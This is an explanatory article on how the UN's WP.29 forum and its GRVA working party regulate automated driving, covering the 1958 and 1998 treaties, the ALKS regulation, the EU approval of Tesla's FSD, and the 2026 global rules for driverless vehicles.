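# WP.29 and GRVA: how the UN regulates automated driving

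## The forum, its two treaties and the turn to automated driving, 1952 to 2019

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, is the United Nations body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for road vehicles. These rules cover brakes, lamps, seat belts, exhaust emissions and, in recent years, the software that drives a car. "WP" stands for working party. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), one of the UN's five regional commissions, and UNECE's Inland Transport Committee supervises it. UNECE has 56 member states, including the United States and Canada.

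The forum began in June 1952 as a group of experts on the technical requirements of vehicles. In 1958 European governments concluded the treaty that is still the basis for most of its work. According to *UN Vehicle Regulations*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the forum, the treaty was originally meant to ease trade in automotive equipment within Europe. A 1995 revision opened it to countries outside Europe. Japan joined in 1998 and Australia in 2000. The working party took the name World Forum in March 2000.

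Any UN member state may now take part in the forum, according to UNECE's official guide, *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019). The forum meets three times a year. Six subsidiary working parties of specialists, each meeting twice a year, do the technical work on subjects such as lighting, noise and crash protection. Their abbreviations begin with GR, from the French *groupe des rapporteurs*.

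### One car, two systems

A car sold in Germany, Japan and the United States must have brakes that satisfy the authorities in all three countries. Those authorities regulate brakes in two different ways.

Germany uses type approval. The manufacturer submits the braking system to the national approval authority, which tests it against the relevant UN rule or has a designated test house do so. If the system passes, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer may sell cars fitted with it. The manufacturer then certifies that every car leaving the factory matches the approved type, and the authority must verify that production continues to match it. If Japan applies the same UN rule, it must accept the German approval without retesting the brakes.

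In the United States, the manufacturer checks the brakes against the federal safety standards and certifies that they comply, a system called self-certification. The government doesn't examine them before the car goes on sale, but the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can later obtain cars from the market and test them. The German approval has no legal force there, so the manufacturer has to show that the same brakes meet a second set of rules, and where the two sets conflict it has to build two versions.

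Both systems allow recalls, as Richard Damm, the German official who chaired the forum's working party on automated vehicles, told a UNECE (2024) press conference. They differ more over technology that no rule yet covers. An American manufacturer can generally sell a feature that no federal standard forbids. Under type approval, the authority needs a rule to approve against or must use a special exemption procedure for new technologies. Manufacturers who want to sell automated cars in type-approval countries therefore have a strong interest in getting rules written.

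### The treaties of 1958 and 1998

WP.29 administers one treaty built around type approval and another that works with either type approval or self-certification. (A third, from 1997, covers periodic inspection of cars already in use.) States and regional organisations that join a treaty are called contracting parties.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it produces | UN Regulations | Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) |
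| Some of its parties | EU and its member states, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia | United States, Canada, China and India, as well as the EU, United Kingdom and Japan |
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of those present and voting | Consensus: a single vote against defeats the text |
| After the vote | Six months for objections; more than one-fifth of the parties can block | Parties that voted in favour put the text through their national procedure |
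| Recognition of other parties' approvals | Required among parties applying the same regulation | None |
| Size in 2019 | 56 parties, 149 regulations | 38 parties, 20 GTRs |

Under the 1958 Agreement each country has one vote, and the European Union may cast the votes of its member states, which makes it by far the largest voter. The overview *自動車基準調和世界フォーラム（WP.29）の概要*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), counts 59 countries in the treaty besides the EU. If all 59 vote, a new regulation needs 48 votes. The EU's 27 votes are far too few to adopt one alone but more than enough to block it.

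The threshold used to be two-thirds, or 40 votes on the same count, so the EU would have needed 13 allies instead of 21. In 2014 Japan prepared a proposal to raise the threshold, and Australia offered to co-sponsor it, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs. The treaty's third revision introduced the four-fifths rule in 2017. Before each session, the EU's Council of ministers adopts a decision fixing the Union's position for the vote, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026).

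After a successful vote, the UN notifies the parties of the new regulation. If more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it does not take effect. By the Japanese count, that means twelve countries. If fewer object, the regulation enters into force for everyone except the objectors and those that have said they do not intend to apply it. Parties can also choose which existing regulations to apply, and can stop applying one at a year's notice. In 2019 Thailand was a party to the treaty but was bound by none of its regulations.

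Parties that do apply a regulation must let products approved by another party onto their markets without asking for further tests, documents or markings. This mutual recognition depends on trust in foreign authorities, and the treaty has a procedure for products that don't conform. A party that finds one informs the authority that approved it, which must get the fault corrected. If the product breaches the technical requirements, other parties may ban its sale in the meantime, after weighing the effect on safety or the environment. If the fault persists after three months, or six with an extension, the approving party must suspend or withdraw the approval.

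The 1998 Agreement requires far less of its parties. Japan, the United States and the European Community led the negotiations, and the United States was the first to sign. A party that votes for a GTR must submit it to its own rule-making process and try to reach a decision quickly. It may still decide against adoption, but must then notify the UN and give its reasons within 60 days. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must report on its progress annually. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes these steps as expected of every party, but the treaty text imposes them only on those that voted in favour. A party can abstain without blocking the GTR or taking on these duties.

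Mutual recognition is a harder obstacle to the United States joining the 1958 Agreement than its use of self-certification. To apply UN Regulations, the United States would have to accept a foreign authority's approval as sufficient for the American market. UNECE describes the 1998 Agreement as a way to take part for countries that are not ready, or not able, to accept that obligation. Self-certification cannot fully explain the American absence, because the 1958 Agreement expressly admits countries that self-certify. South Korea, which self-certifies, has been a party since 2004. Australia is also a party, although it issues no type approvals, as its delegate noted in a record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

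China is a clearer example because it checks vehicles before sale, much as Europe does. Its method would fit the 1958 treaty well enough, yet it has joined only the 1998 Agreement, which lets it help write global rules and then adapt them at home. In January 2026 its delegate described a Chinese regulation on automated driving that was based on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions to suit the national system. A party to the 1958 treaty can also keep national rules, but it cannot impose them on a product that holds a valid approval under a UN Regulation that the party applies.

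### From proposal to vote

A new rule starts as a written proposal to WP.29. A steering committee, made up of the forum's officers, the heads of its working parties and representatives of the EU, Japan and the United States, considers whether it belongs on the agenda. If the forum agrees, it assigns the work to one of the six working parties, which often hands the drafting to an informal working group of experts. The working party has to weigh the available technology and the costs and benefits of different levels of strictness. It then sends a recommended text back to WP.29, where every participant can comment, including countries that belong to neither treaty. A committee of the parties to the treaty concerned votes on the text. A text that fails as a GTR can still become a UN Regulation, and vice versa.

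Only governments vote in those committees, but between six and fifteen non-governmental organisations attend a typical session. The International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers (OICA) attends regularly, as do bodies for parts suppliers (CLEPA) and motorcycle makers (IMMA). These organisations supply data, sometimes pay for tests, and sometimes write proposals at the technical experts' request.

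They are involved even more closely in drafting the text in the informal groups. The group set up in 2024 to write the rules for automated driving had leaders from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Its secretaries came from OICA, the American carmakers' policy council, a Japanese standards centre and the engineers' association SAE International.

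This arrangement raises a concern about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. A trade body that supplies the data, suggests the wording and runs the secretariat can influence a rule without having a vote, perhaps most of all through what the draft leaves out. A government with a small technical staff may have little information of its own to check the draft against.

The usual defence of involving manufacturers in writing the rules is that they know best how their systems work and fail, and that a rule written without them could easily be untestable. Manufacturers also have to persuade many governments, some of which have rival industries at home. The forum publishes its documents, and anyone may watch its sessions.

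That answer seems good where industry wants something that governments can see and dislike, but it is weaker where a requirement is missing and nobody notices. Openness has limits too, since it mostly helps those who can afford to attend. In 2019 the forum and its subsidiary bodies met for 54.5 days a year. Australia backed proxy voting in 2014 because some delegations found Geneva too far away, and a charity for road victims is hardly better able to attend than the Australian government.

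### Driver assistance and automated driving

WP.29 needed a way to define self-driving cars before it could write rules for them. The common vocabulary comes from SAE International, whose scale sorts systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how the human and the machine divide the driving.

At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both at once, but the human is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. Systems at Levels 0 to 2 count as driver assistance.

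From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system still needs a person who is ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not, because it brings the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. Both work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed them. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

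A higher level on the scale does not mean a more skilled system. A Level 2 system may cope with busy city streets, while a Level 3 system handles only slow motorway traffic. The difference is that the Level 3 system, rather than the driver, has to notice the stopped lorry ahead. This is a large change for regulators, who can rely on an attentive human as the last safeguard when they write rules for driver assistance, but must require evidence that a car with an ADS is safe without one.

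In June 2024, François Guichard, the UNECE official who is secretary to the working party on automated vehicles, said that probably half of all new vehicles had Level 1 or 2 systems. Level 3 was still rare, and no manufacturer was selling a mass-produced Level 4 car.

### GRVA and the Framework Document

WP.29's experts had been discussing automation since about 2014, both in an informal group on intelligent transport systems and in GRRF, the working party on brakes and running gear, which dealt with automatic steering. By 2018 the Inland Transport Committee had asked the forum to consider a dedicated working party. Governments disagreed about what form it should take, according to the record of the June 2018 session in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Vehicles* (2018).

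They had three options. GRRF could become the new group and pass some of its other tasks elsewhere. It could do the same and also coordinate the remaining working parties. Or the forum could add a seventh group and keep the existing six unchanged. China wanted the seventh group, and India favoured one in the long run. Australia, France, Japan, Switzerland and the EU supported the first option, and Russia reserved its position.

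The United States opposed the conversion because the new group would have no coordinating role. It also complained that the forum was deciding too quickly, on the basis of an informal document, and apparently against its own rules of procedure. WP.29 went ahead anyway, with immediate effect, and promised a review within twelve months. The forum decides questions of its own organisation by simple majority, so the American objection could not stop the conversion, though the same objection would have blocked a GTR.

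The new body was the Working Party on Automated/Autonomous and Connected Vehicles, or GRVA. It kept responsibility for brakes and steering, gave up tyres and vehicle couplings, and took on automated driving and cybersecurity. In 2024 its chair was Damm, of Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, and its vice-chairs were C. Chen of China's industry ministry and T. Naono of Japan's transport ministry (IEU Monitoring, 2024). In July 2026 Guichard was still secretary and China still held a vice-chair, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Working parties elect their officers every year, and the agenda for GRVA's September session included an election (UNECE, 2026), so some of the 2024 officers may have been replaced.

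GRVA received its programme in June 2019, when WP.29 adopted the Framework Document on Automated/Autonomous Vehicles. China, the European Union, Japan and the United States had proposed it together, so the plan had the support of the main participants in both treaties. The document is guidance and does not bind manufacturers. Its central principle is that an automated vehicle must not create intolerable risk, meaning that while driving itself it should cause no accident involving injury or death that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This wording allows for some crashes, but it does not specify whether "preventable" means preventable by an ordinary driver, an expert or an ideal machine.

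Under that principle, the document lists the subjects that rules would have to cover. The car should recognise and respond to other road users, stay within its operational design domain, and reach a safe state when a fault occurs or the human fails to take over. It should make clear to the user who is driving. Manufacturers would have to validate the system's safety, protect it against hackers and manage software updates. The car would also need to record crash data and, in a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), whether the human or the system was driving. The document lists crashworthiness, inspection, consumer education and the car's behaviour after a crash as subjects for later.

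A table in the document set tasks and deadlines for these subjects. One informal group was to define what an automated vehicle must be able to do, and another was to work out how to test it. Other groups were to handle data recording, and cybersecurity together with software updates. The first results, including Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, came within a year. The general rules for automated driving were not adopted until 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

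## Rules for cars that still need a driver, 2020 to 2026

WP.29 adopted Regulation No. 157 on Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) on 24 June 2020, together with rules on cybersecurity and software updates (Nos. 155 and 156). No. 157 was the first binding international rule for a car that drives itself. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. An ALKS is a Level 3 automated driving system, so the driver may stop watching the road, although the name suggests driver assistance.

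The original version covered only passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h. The road had to be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, these conditions limited its use to motorway traffic jams.

### From activation to standstill

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) allows the system to start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The road and weather must also be suitable, the system must have passed its self-check, and the data recorder must be working.

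The car then stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. At 60 km/h, the gap must be at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. The car's sensors must reach at least 46 metres ahead and cover the full width of the lanes on either side. The driver can watch a film on the built-in screen if national traffic law allows it, but can't sleep. The car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if nothing changes within 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over.

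The car also makes this request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, if a fault occurs, or if the car is about to leave the kind of road it can handle. The film stops as soon as the demand begins. Within four seconds, the demand must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.

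If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which begins at least ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. Under the 2020 rules the car slows down in its own lane, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s², switches on its hazard lights and stops. Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, but less so than driving on with nobody in charge. The car may not move off again until someone operates it by hand.

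Regulation No. 157 also introduced the DSSAD, the recorder that the 2019 Framework Document had called for. It logs each activation, takeover request and deactivation. It also logs the cause, such as the driver braking for a deactivation, or a fault or unbuckled belt for a takeover request. Investigators need other data to find out why a car crashed. Some of it comes from the separate event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar measurements for the seconds around an impact.

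### Which crashes must the car avoid?

An active ALKS must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Regulation No. 157 makes this phrase from the Framework Document more precise. It uses a formula for one common danger and, for most others, compares the system with an imaginary human driver.

The formula applies when a slower car cuts in from the next lane. Time to collision is the time left before impact if neither car changes speed. The regulation measures it when the intruding car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The ALKS must avoid a crash if

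time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed, the difference between the two cars' speeds. The first term is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would only just remove the closing speed. Braking of that kind takes up a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing by v turns it into a time. The 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction before the brakes bite.

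If an ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car pulls in front of it at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The threshold is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. If the gap is larger, the ALKS must avoid the crash. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the threshold rises to about 1.5 seconds, or 21 metres. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

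For situations without a specific rule, the car must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation's guidance simulates this driver. In the original model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the ALKS must avoid it too. The 2022 amendment added a second model, from the European Commission's research centre, in which the driver brakes early and gently as the risk builds.

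These figures set the bar near an alert human and well short of a perfect machine. The simulated driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after the danger becomes perceptible. The cut-in rule gives the ALKS 0.72 seconds of visible movement and then 0.35 seconds to react, 1.07 seconds in all. (The two clocks don't start at exactly the same moment, so the comparison is rough.)

The rules are explicit enough to program, and Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, described the first steps towards building an ALKS into an open-source traffic simulator. It is harder to tell whether the simulated driver correctly separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. The guidance applies the models to three kinds of event: another car cuts in, a car ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes. It describes each event with a few numbers, while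 real drivers change speed and direction in less regular ways.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) tested the effect of this simplification by running the driver models through events recorded in real traffic and then through simplified versions of the same events. The outcomes differed, and the size of the difference depended on the type of event, the driver model and the measure of success. A crash could therefore count as preventable in the recorded event but unpreventable in the simplified version. The study compared simulations only with one another, so it does not show whether careful people react as the models do.

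Automatic emergency braking has a simpler test. Regulations No. 152 (cars and vans) and No. 131 (lorries and buses) set speeds and targets for a test track, and the vehicle passes if it brakes enough. Track tests aren't sufficient for an ALKS because no track can reproduce everything that happens on a motorway, so the approval authority also audits the manufacturer's safety analysis.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

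In September 2020, before the regulation was in force, Germany's expert proposed to GRVA raising the maximum speed to 130 km/h, the recommended speed on the Autobahn. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs.

Their caution is understandable because stopping distance rises steeply with speed. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 109 metres from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time. A sensor range of 46 metres is therefore adequate in a traffic jam but far too short at motorway speed. Stopping in lane is also far more dangerous when the traffic behind is moving fast.

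According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 adopted the increase in June 2022, along with automated lane changes and further requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre and data collection. UNECE's amended *UN Regulation No. 157* took effect on 4 January 2023.

### Few Level 3 cars

Japan and South Korea made their own rules for Level 3 driving before the UN did. South Korea published its safety standard in January 2020, and Japan's amended vehicle and traffic laws made Level 3 driving legal from April. In November 2020 Japan's transport ministry approved the Honda Legend, whose system could drive in congested expressway traffic at up to about 50 km/h. Honda offered 100 of these cars, on lease only, from March 2021.

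Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Mercedes began selling the system in Germany in May 2022, limited to 60 km/h. In December 2024 the authority approved a version for 95 km/h, still well below what the amended regulation allowed. In January 2026 Mercedes presented a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot and promoted a Level 2 system for city streets instead. By then the law was no longer the main obstacle. A Level 3 system needs expensive sensors and backup brakes and steering, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for the driving, yet it works on only a small part of most journeys.

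In Britain the argument was about whether an ALKS should be called automated. The government asked for evidence in August 2020, when it was considering allowing the system at up to 70 mph. Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, and the Association of British Insurers objected that the system could not change lanes to escape danger and might not recognise debris or the red X that closes a motorway lane. They argued that a car that depends on its driver in these situations should be called assisted, and that drivers who are told otherwise will trust it too much. Insurers also had money at stake, because a 2018 law made them pay first for crashes caused by a car listed as self-driving.

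In April 2021 the government replied that cars with an ALKS could legally count as self-driving, provided they had type approval and no evidence cast doubt on their ability to drive themselves. The regulation partly supports this position, because it requires the car to handle an unresponsive driver and its own failures without help. But the car would do so by stopping in a live lane, which was much of what worried the insurers.

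### Driver assistance and its limits

Most buyers encounter automation as Level 2 driver assistance. For years the main rule was Regulation No. 79 on steering. It lets a car steer within its lane only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. The system must give a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands and an audible one after at most 30, and it must switch itself off if the driver ignores them. Automated lane changes are allowed only on motorway-type roads, and the driver must start them with the indicator. The system may not take a bend with more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a limit that a car at 80 km/h reaches on a curve with a radius of about 165 metres. Drivers find that such systems stop steering on bends that are easy to drive.

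UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on Driver Control Assistance Systems, entered into force on 22 September 2024. It took a more flexible approach and covers assistance on a much wider range of roads, including city streets. To keep the driver engaged, the car must monitor hands and eyes, warn a distracted driver with growing urgency and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. In the first version, drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and start or confirm each manoeuvre. Later amendments allowed the system to begin manoeuvres by itself on motorways.

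The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based campaign group, has opposed this loosening, especially the combination of hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. A Level 2 system relies on the driver's attention, but a driver with nothing to do tends to stop paying attention. Eye monitoring helps, though a camera can more easily detect where drivers are looking than whether they are thinking about the road.

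### Tesla's exemption

Tesla wanted to go further than Regulation No. 171 allowed. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. It steers, brakes, turns and changes lanes in cities and on motorways while the driver watches with their hands off the wheel.

On 22 November 2025 Tesla argued on X that some European rules were outdated and that changing FSD to comply with them would make the software unsafe or unusable in many situations. Tesla also said that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had committed to approval in February 2026, and urged Tesla drivers to thank the authority. RDW replied that February was only the date by which Tesla was expected to show that the system met the standards. It asked the public to stop contacting its customer service, since this would not affect the schedule.

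RDW pointed out that EU law already allows exceptions to outdated rules. Under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, an authority can approve technology that conflicts with existing requirements. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the manufacturer must prove that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements demand. Ford had already used Article 39 for its hands-off motorway system. Tesla was partly right about the rules, but it had to prove that its own system met this safety standard.

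RDW granted FSD Supervised a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, valid only in the Netherlands. According to RDW, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are ready to take the wheel, and the system locks for a time if the driver remains inattentive. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described the evidence in June. RDW had spent more than 18 months on the assessment, including over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD, and compared test cars running the software with recent Teslas without it.

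This is a serious examination, but outsiders can't check much of it because RDW treats part of the manufacturer's information as commercially sensitive. People driving test cars may also be more attentive than ordinary customers. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied critics' allegations that Tesla had supplied misleading safety data. In April, RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it used the weaker phrase "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test.

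RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents", but did not say how much of that distance the software drove. Western European countries typically record around five road deaths per billion kilometres, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would result in about 0.1 deaths on average. The record can rule out a system that fails constantly, but it is too short to show that FSD is as safe as a human driver. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

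### The European vote

Other EU states may accept the Dutch approval for their own roads. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, when ETSC sent the remaining transport ministers a list of safety questions (ETSC, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). Slovenia had followed by September (Avto magazin, *Slovenija je že rekla da, Evropa pa je potegnila zavoro*, 2026). In early November the approval was valid in ten states, including the Netherlands, Croatia and Latvia (IT之家, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Finland accepted it that month (Vimal, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*, 2026), as did Italy. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* put the total at twelve on 2 December.

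The main dispute was about speeding, because FSD let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Just Auto reported that an Estonian official was also concerned about this, but that Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority took a similar view of responsibility. The driver's responsibility determines who pays the fine, but it isn't a reason to approve software that will drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on request.

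Germany made its support conditional on a new name and a 10% cap, according to IT之家. In October its transport minister backed rapid EU approval (Stan (2026), *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). On 3 November RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and the speed margin returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, Jakobi reports. The regulators obtained these concessions mostly by bargaining over votes rather than from the text of any regulation.

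EU-wide approval needs votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The ten accepting states named here and Germany have about 44% of the population, so Tesla still needs other large countries. The committee held no vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission has moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi cites a Commission letter saying that everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are necessary.

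Accounts differ on what a defeat would mean. RDW wrote in 2025 that without a majority the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and other states could decide for themselves, but Jakobi reports that the national approvals would lapse after six months. Article 39 supports Jakobi's account if the Commission formally refuses authorisation, while RDW's description fits the present situation, in which nobody has decided.

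EU authorisation would affect much more than Tesla, because Article 40 would oblige the Commission to start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation No. 171 in Geneva. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC says it believes the system goes beyond even the next planned amendments to that regulation. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore calls the vote a major policy decision, and objects that the committee will vote behind closed doors, with no formal chance for outsiders to see the evidence or comment. WP.29 would debate the amendment in public, but only after the cars were already on the road across the EU.

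## The global regulation on driverless vehicles, 2019 to 2026

Regulation No. 157 could set exact requirements because it covered a narrow task. On a motorway without pedestrians, most dangers come from vehicles changing lane or speed, which a formula can describe. A driverless taxi in a city also meets cyclists, roadworks, police officers waving traffic through a red light and children running out from between parked cars.

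### Too many situations to test

If a test programme varies ten features of a street scene, such as the light, the rain and the position of a pedestrian, and gives each five possible values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. A regulator could pick fifty for a test track, but a manufacturer that knew the list could tune its software to pass those fifty.

Public roads are more realistic, but gathering enough evidence there takes too long. At the Western European rate of about five deaths per billion kilometres, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than ordinary traffic. (The formula uses 3 because, when three deaths are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.) A hundred cars averaging 40 km/h day and night would need 17 years, and every major software update would raise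 doubts about whether the earlier kilometres still counted.

A simulator can run millions of situations in a night, but the results depend on how well it models sensors, tyres and the behaviour of other people. Each method has a serious weakness, so the experts in Geneva set out to combine them.

### Two expert groups, then one

The 2019 Framework Document assigned the requirements to one informal group, FRAV (Functional Requirements for Automated and Autonomous Vehicles), and the tests to another, VMAD (Validation Method for Automated Driving). FRAV started from five broad requirements: the system should drive safely, interact safely with its user, manage critical situations, cope with its own failures and remain safe throughout its life.

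*Automated driving safety validation* (2020), a paper for VMAD from two French ministry directorates, argued that driverless systems needed widely accepted safety rules and an efficient way to validate them, for public acceptance as well as for safety. VMAD's solution was the New Assessment/Test Method. It starts from a catalogue of traffic scenarios and has five pillars:

- Simulation covers many variations of each scenario, including those too dangerous to stage.
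- Track tests repeat a few of them with a real vehicle and show whether the simulator predicted its behaviour.
- Tests on public roads expose the vehicle to traffic that nobody scripted.
- An audit examines how the manufacturer finds and controls hazards.
- Monitoring and reporting after the launch can reveal that the earlier evidence was wrong.

VMAD had a first version of this method in 2021, while FRAV was still working on the requirements the method was meant to test. The groups later combined their results in joint guidelines, and in 2024 a single informal group took over to turn the guidelines into law. It drafted a GTR and a UN Regulation side by side, with largely the same technical content, so that countries with either approval system could use that content. GRVA approved both drafts in January 2026.

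### What the system must do

The two texts cover automated driving from Level 3 up. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN Regulation applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and quadricycles (small four-wheeled vehicles). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows approval for only three uses: transport within a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking. The UN texts have no such list, a choice that Siddartha Khastgir welcomed in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

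The automated driving system (ADS) must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, quotes the main rules, including one that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also respond to relevant objects and events, and try to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The draft sets no reaction time, braking rate or maximum number of crashes.

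Regulation No. 157 specifies its reference driver's response times in fractions of a second. Under the new rules, manufacturers may choose how to represent the driver. A British proposal for the guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have them explain their choice and take national differences into account. They could simulate a reference driver, as No. 157 does, or specify how a careful driver behaves.

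A month before the vote, Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with animals and AI, asked GRVA to include animals in the definition of "road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects under that definition. GRVA postponed the question until after the vote.

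When the system can't continue, it must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a standstill. The cause may be a fault, a collision, a departure from the operational design domain or a user who fails to take over.

The rules for users matter most at Level 3. The system must confirm at once whether an attempt to switch it on has succeeded, and must guard against foreseeable misuse. The new text is less exact than No. 157 about handing control back to a person. GlobalAutoRegs lists additions that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed in autumn 2026. One would stop any film as soon as the handover begins, as No. 157 already requires. Another would correct wording that could suggest the car must start handing over control whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready.

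### A robotaxi from application to crash

A company might want to run taxis without steering wheels in central Hamburg, at up to 50 km/h and in any weather except snow and dense fog. With the new UN Regulation in force, it would apply to the German approval authority.

The authority first examines the company, which must have a safety management system covering development, production and operation, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can stop a software release and whether anyone has ever done so.

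The company then describes the operational design domain, including its streets, speeds, weather and traffic, and analyses what could go wrong there. It can use the industry standards ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a camera that stops working, and ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. UL 4600 helps companies build and check safety cases. The company can offer its use of these standards as evidence, but the authority still has to judge the result. Regulation No. 157 already requires its assessors to be competent in both ISO standards.

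All this material goes into the safety case. Its top claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk in this part of Hamburg. A smaller claim might be that the taxi can avoid pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The argument for this claim is that the taxi slows down wherever vans block its view. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 6 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. The evidence consists of simulations, track tests with dummies and records of real driving.

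The authority has to decide whether to believe the simulations, so the company must show that its simulator matches reality. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a June 2026 change to the GTR that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. If nobody has compared the simulated sensors with real ones in heavy rain, the company can't use the simulator to prove that the taxi is safe in those conditions. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests before it grants approval.

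The company may have remote staff who help a taxi that gets stuck. A British paper of October 2026 distinguishes staff who only give the system information from those who drive the car. It suggests agreeing on definitions first, and then perhaps on rules for what the taxi must do when expected help doesn't come. These basic terms were still unsettled four months after the vote, which is surprising because robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff.

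Once the taxis are running, the company must monitor them and report safety-relevant events. Learning from crashes alone is slow, so experts also look for warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two of these signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the study recorded human drivers, and the warning signs may be different for automated systems.

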